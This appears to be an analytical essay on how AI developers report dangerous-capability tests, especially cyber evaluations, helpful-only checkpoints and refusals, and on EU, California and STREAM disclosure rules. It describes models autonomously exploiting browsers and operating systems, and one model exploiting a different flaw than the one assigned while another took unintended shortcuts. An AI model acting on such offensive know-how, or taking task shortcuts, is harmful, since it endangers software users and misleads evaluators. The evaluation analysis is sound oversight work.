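Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about the old software flaws it was tested on during training. In one task, Astra received credit even though it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead took control of the program using a different flaw, from a later year, that it recalled.

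OpenAI therefore built a second set from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The drop from 100% to 31.5% exaggerates the effect of contamination because the two figures are scored differently. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes full control, while the 31.5% is the success rate for single attempts. A model with that rate would succeed at least once in five attempts on up to 85% of flaws, or fewer if it keeps succeeding on the same ones. The scoring difference could therefore account for most of the drop. Contamination may explain some of the rest, and the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

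For the same reason, ExploitBench scores from different companies aren't comparable. Anthropic counts every run in its result for Mythos 5.1, which is 222 full exploits in 410 runs (54%), so comparing it with Astra's 100% greatly overstates the difference between the models.

Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that were less exposed to contamination:

| Test | Task | Astra | Sol |
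|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

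The strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from two long laboratory trials. OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it web access, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to write a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

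These trials closely match the first condition for Critical, except that they involved only two targets and the condition calls for "many". The security company Irregular provided broader evidence, but its results were less clear. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

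The two sets of results may differ because of elicitation. Irregular tested Astra without internet access, while OpenAI gave it internet access, many assistants and more than a day to work. The two may also have used different standards for "hardened". OpenAI was right not to wait for a successful attack in every category, since testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Refusals in OpenAI's cyber tests

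In the biology part of the Astra card, OpenAI says it used a helpful-only model in areas where it had trained Astra to refuse. It also trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, so the same reasoning seems to apply there. But OpenAI reports only one Astra result on each cyber test and gives no refusal rates.

OpenAI may have found that Astra rarely refused these tasks. Astra scored too high on ExploitBench and SRE-Bench to have refused often, but it could have refused many more tasks on ExploitGym, where it scored 42.4%. OpenAI gives no partial credit on ExploitGym, so Astra would have scored zero on a task even if it had stopped just before the final step of an attack.

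GPT-6.2 shows why this could soon matter more. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cyber, as thezvi notes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the set of recent vulnerabilities, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also tightened its default limits on high-risk requests and acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae. Someone who tested only the public products might therefore wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at hacking.

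The UK AI Security Institute avoided at least part of this problem. It spent five months building a simulated company network with no planned attack route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median of about 15 hours and $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

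The institute said that the OpenAI models it tested lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. "Guardrails" could mean classifiers, refusal training or both. The main finding holds either way, because a model that succeeds every time wasn't held back by refusals, but the distinction could matter for Sol, which may have failed some runs because it declined to continue.

### Google's cyber tests of Gemini

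For its cyber assessment, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked specialists how much each stage had cost the attackers. It then used test challenges to estimate how much a model could reduce those costs.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tests a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. On two of the 11, the model used an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them as solved. The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had already crossed.

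Google DeepMind then relied on a newer set of 13 challenges to conclude that the model was below the CCL itself. Each challenge simulates a whole attack with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind calls the results preliminary. It doesn't report how many stages the model completed, so the score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show how close the model came to finishing any challenge.

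Google does not mention refusals in its account of either set. Refusals could have hidden very little on the older challenges, since the model solved almost all of them. Google also makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts a single success as a solution, which removes the effect of occasional refusals. Refusals could affect results on the newer challenges more. A model that writes one exploit without refusing might still refuse once it has entered a network and the next step is to attack another machine. If it refused at that point every time, even 200 attempts wouldn't show whether it could have finished the challenge.

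Lack of skill is still the more likely explanation for a score of zero from a November 2025 model. OpenAI's gpt-oss and o3 failed at similar tasks a few months earlier, mostly because of general weaknesses rather than refusals. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, who used a "similar earlier version", also found that it worked quickly on well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Google's conclusion was probably correct, but the published zero supports it less strongly than it first appears to.

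Public descriptions of the Gemini 4 cyber tests use broader terms, such as the "without guardrails" label on Carbon's external benchmarks. "Guardrails" could mean classifiers, refusals or both, as with the UK tests of OpenAI's models.

### When the missing details matter most

As in biology, which version a developer tested matters more when the developer places a model below a threshold than above it. If Astra broke into a hardened operating system with its refusal training intact, it would be at least as capable without that training. Only errors that raise scores, such as contamination or cheating, could undermine a Critical rating, and a helpful-only test wouldn't reveal them.

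For a model below the threshold, the developer has to show that the model's failures came from a lack of ability. Anthropic's evidence is fairly convincing because Mythos 5.1 wrote exploits so readily, although Anthropic's tests don't cover whole operations. Google's evidence is less convincing because its decision depends on a test that Gemini 3 Pro failed completely.

Testing a helpful-only version would be the most direct check, but that version might be slightly less skilled than the final model, as some were in biology. An easier first step would be to read a sample of the failed runs and count how many ended in a refusal. Google's experts had already read transcripts from the older challenges to look for shortcuts, so they could check the 13 new ones for refusals in the same way. Google could publish that count without giving attackers any useful information.

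## What laws, codes and reporting standards ask developers to disclose

Neither the European Union's code of practice for AI models nor California's AI transparency law requires a developer to tell the public whether it tested a helpful-only version. The EU code comes close to requiring the test, and it requires developers to give a regulator a detailed account of their testing. Researchers have proposed two voluntary standards for published results, STREAM and Evaluation Cards.

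| | Testing without refusals | Reporting to a regulator | Reporting to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Evaluators get the version with the fewest safety measures, if one exists | Full results, including elicitation and differences between versions | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California law | No specific duty, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
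| STREAM | None | None | Version, safeguards and elicitation for each chemical or biological benchmark |
| Evaluation Cards | None | None | A standard record of each published result |

### Testing under the EU code

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they meet some of these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Following the code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it in 2025. The duties took effect on August 2 of that year, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview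 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The chapter mentions helpful-only models twice. Before release, a model's evaluators must have adequate access to it, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The same rule covers the independent outside evaluators that developers must normally involve. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight AI companies, using these rules as a reference point.

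After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the "corresponding" version with the fewest mitigations. A helpful-only model from a much earlier checkpoint would be hard to describe as "corresponding" to the public version. The rule on testing before release does not require the two versions to correspond.

"If it exists" means a developer doesn't have to build a helpful-only model, but it still has to deal with refusals. The code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. If a developer's own risk scenarios include a thief who could train the refusals away, its testers should be able to do something comparable. Testers must also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that could "lead to artificially lowered capability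 estimates".

Developers can meet the elicitation rule in many ways, and a report that shows strong effort in one respect may still leave out refusals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts flexible token limits in cyber tests and best-of-five scores in CBRN tests as evidence of elicitation, but neither would reveal an ability if the model refused every time.

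### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

By the time it releases a model, a company that follows the code must give a Model Report to the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's risks and explain how testers elicited the model's abilities, how scores compare across versions, and what access internal and outside testers had. The code doesn't specifically require developers to explain how they removed refusals, though a full account of elicitation could include this.

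The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could expose refusals that the written account leaves out, but if a model refused 10% of the questions, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a refusal. The AI Office can ask for more.

Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. thezvi wanted to know something similar about Mythos 5.2, namely which result would have changed Anthropic's decision. The AI Office should therefore receive an answer even if the public doesn't.

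The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. It has to release a summary publicly only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the developer may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary could meet these terms without naming a checkpoint or mentioning refusals.

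Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap. If they test a model after release and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. This limit doesn't cover tests before release, such as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve the report METR published on that work. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and plans to keep publishing its own reports when that would help transparency.

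METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might combine its European and Californian duties in one document. It includes a promise to give outside evaluators model versions with minimal safety mitigations. That promise follows the EU code, since California's law contains nothing similar.

### California's transparency law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover an equally capable model trained with less computing power.

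Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as that report. All of them must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
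- the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

The act doesn't set a minimum level of detail for these summaries, and it doesn't mention model versions, refusals or elicitation. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, cyberattacks count only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so the duty may not cover tests of how much a model helps human hackers.

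The act could still make helpful-only testing mandatory for some companies, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to testing a model version that almost never refuses. If that document is also OpenAI's framework under California law, breaking the commitment could lead to a civil penalty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. OpenAI would arguably also have to mention the test in its transparency report, as one of the steps it took to follow its framework. Vaguer frameworks create weaker duties, which gives companies a reason not to promise specific tests.

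The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Mythos 5.1 card's incorrect summary of which snapshots Anthropic tested could fall under this ban. But the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a penalty for what looks like a drafting error seems unlikely.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The summaries could cover a helpful-only model that staff use for research, but the state keeps them confidential. Sharing a model with an outside tester such as SecureBio doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can share a railfree version without publishing a report on it.

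### STREAM's criteria

STREAM is a more direct attempt to answer the questions that system cards leave open. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report can earn one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Three of the criteria concern the model and how testers drew out its abilities:

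| Criterion | Required for half a point | Also required for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which versions were tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the released model was not tested, an estimate of how its ability differs |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them or used a modified model | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't; where relevant, how far refusals affected the results |
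| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling methods, tools and supporting software | A detailed account, including any fine-tuning data, computing limits and sampling settings |

Developers can estimate the difference in ability with a brief description, so they don't need a new experiment to earn the full point. A separate criterion covers results under other test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, partly because models sometimes score lower without them.

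STREAM counts only information in the report itself, so Anthropic's addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, which refers readers to an earlier card for its methods, would lose points. STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a clear account of a bad test can score highly.

### How three 2025 reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, and the group then settled disagreements. The researchers also invited the companies to object.

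The Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for the long-form questions on biological threats. The gap in reporting on the long-form questions is unfortunate because refusals affect those results most.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

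Small omissions can hide real progress. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 model both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio used the harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The study covers only three reports from one spring, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Its scores are a poor guide to the much longer cards of 2026.

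### STREAM applied to the Mythos 5.1 card

Anthropic's detailed statement on the snapshots it used for Mythos 5.1 would do better on some of STREAM's requirements than on others.

| STREAM requirement | What the card provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the versions tested | Several snapshots, including the final model and an earlier helpful-only one | Yes |
| Label the version used for each test | The final model for both CB-2 tests; no label for individual CB-1 scores | Partly |
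| Describe how the tested version differs from the released one | "Representative", but with somewhat worse judgment | Yes, briefly |
| State which safeguards were active in each test | Refusal training removed from the helpful-only version, but unclear which CB-1 scores this affects | Partly |
| State how far refusals affected results | Refused or underperformed "occasionally", with no count | Partly |

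The two automated CB-2 tests should get the full point for version, because Anthropic ran them on the final model. The four CB-1 tests would probably get half a point at most. Anthropic could fix most of this by adding two columns to its results, one for the snapshot and one for the number of refusals.

The snapshot statement doesn't cover elicitation, but Anthropic gives some details about it elsewhere in the card, such as the time and token limits for the RNA test.

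However, the first version of STREAM covers benchmarks but not uplift trials or expert probing, which was Anthropic's main basis for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to be useful for such tests too, but say others would need to change.

### Evaluation Cards and unreleased checkpoints

For *Evaluation Cards*, a paper on AI testing in general, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who use test results, and built a public tool that gathers scores from many sources into one format. The tool covers 5,816 models and about 100,000 results.

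Their audit suggests that gaps in system cards are part of a wider problem. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce a result was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time.

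Outsiders usually can't repeat a test on a helpful-only checkpoint because the developer doesn't release it, so a clear record of which model produced the score is especially important. The basic details in the audit include settings such as the prompt template and the maximum number of tokens. A developer could supply all of these without revealing whether the model had refusal training.

The tool also merges different names for the same model, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" don't appear as two models. For unreleased checkpoints, the greater danger is that two models appear as one. If a developer reports a helpful-only score under the released model's name, the database will repeat the mistake. Each checkpoint would need its own entry, linked to the released model.

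Evaluation Cards are useful even when some fields are empty, which makes them easier to adopt than a strict checklist. But a developer could leave out which checkpoint it tested and still have a valid card.

### Reasons to withhold details

Developers have three main reasons to keep some of this information private. The first is that details of a dangerous-capability test can help attackers. They might use a full list of successful prompts to get the same help from the public model, and a method for removing refusals could work on other models whose weights are available.

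The second is security. A helpful-only model is an attractive target because thieves would not have to remove its refusals themselves. Each additional tester with access is another possible source of leaks. The EU code therefore lets developers use fewer evaluators and stricter security for the least protected version. Security is a good reason to limit access to the model and not disclose where it is stored, but a weak reason to hide which checkpoint it came from.

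The third is commercial secrecy. Methods for training models and drawing out their abilities are valuable, and competitors read system cards. Both the EU code and California's law let developers remove commercially sensitive information from what they publish.

These reasons are strongest for elicitation, because a developer may be unable to show how hard it tried without revealing the prompts or training data that worked. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the full details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that party's statement about them. This would work only if the third party had enough access and expertise to find problems. The AI Office could be well placed to do this because it receives unredacted reports, but the EU code doesn't provide for the office to publish such a statement.

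Developers have much weaker reasons to withhold how a tested checkpoint relates to the released model. A developer could write that its helpful-only version was made from the release candidate, that extra training removed the refusals, that it refused 1 of 40 questions, and that it scored within two points of the release candidate on harmless biology tasks. None of this would help someone build a weapon or copy the training method. If a checkpoint's date would reveal too much about the training schedule, the developer could instead say which later stages of training the checkpoint had missed.

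Refusal rates are similarly safe to publish. An attacker can't use the refusal rate of a model that only a few testers can access, and anyone can estimate the public model's rate by asking it questions.

Some details will still be too sensitive to publish, and California's law handles them sensibly. A developer that redacts part of a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. But this rule doesn't cover information that the developer never included in the document. Developers could voluntarily mark those omissions too, so that readers know whether a developer withheld a result or never ran the test.
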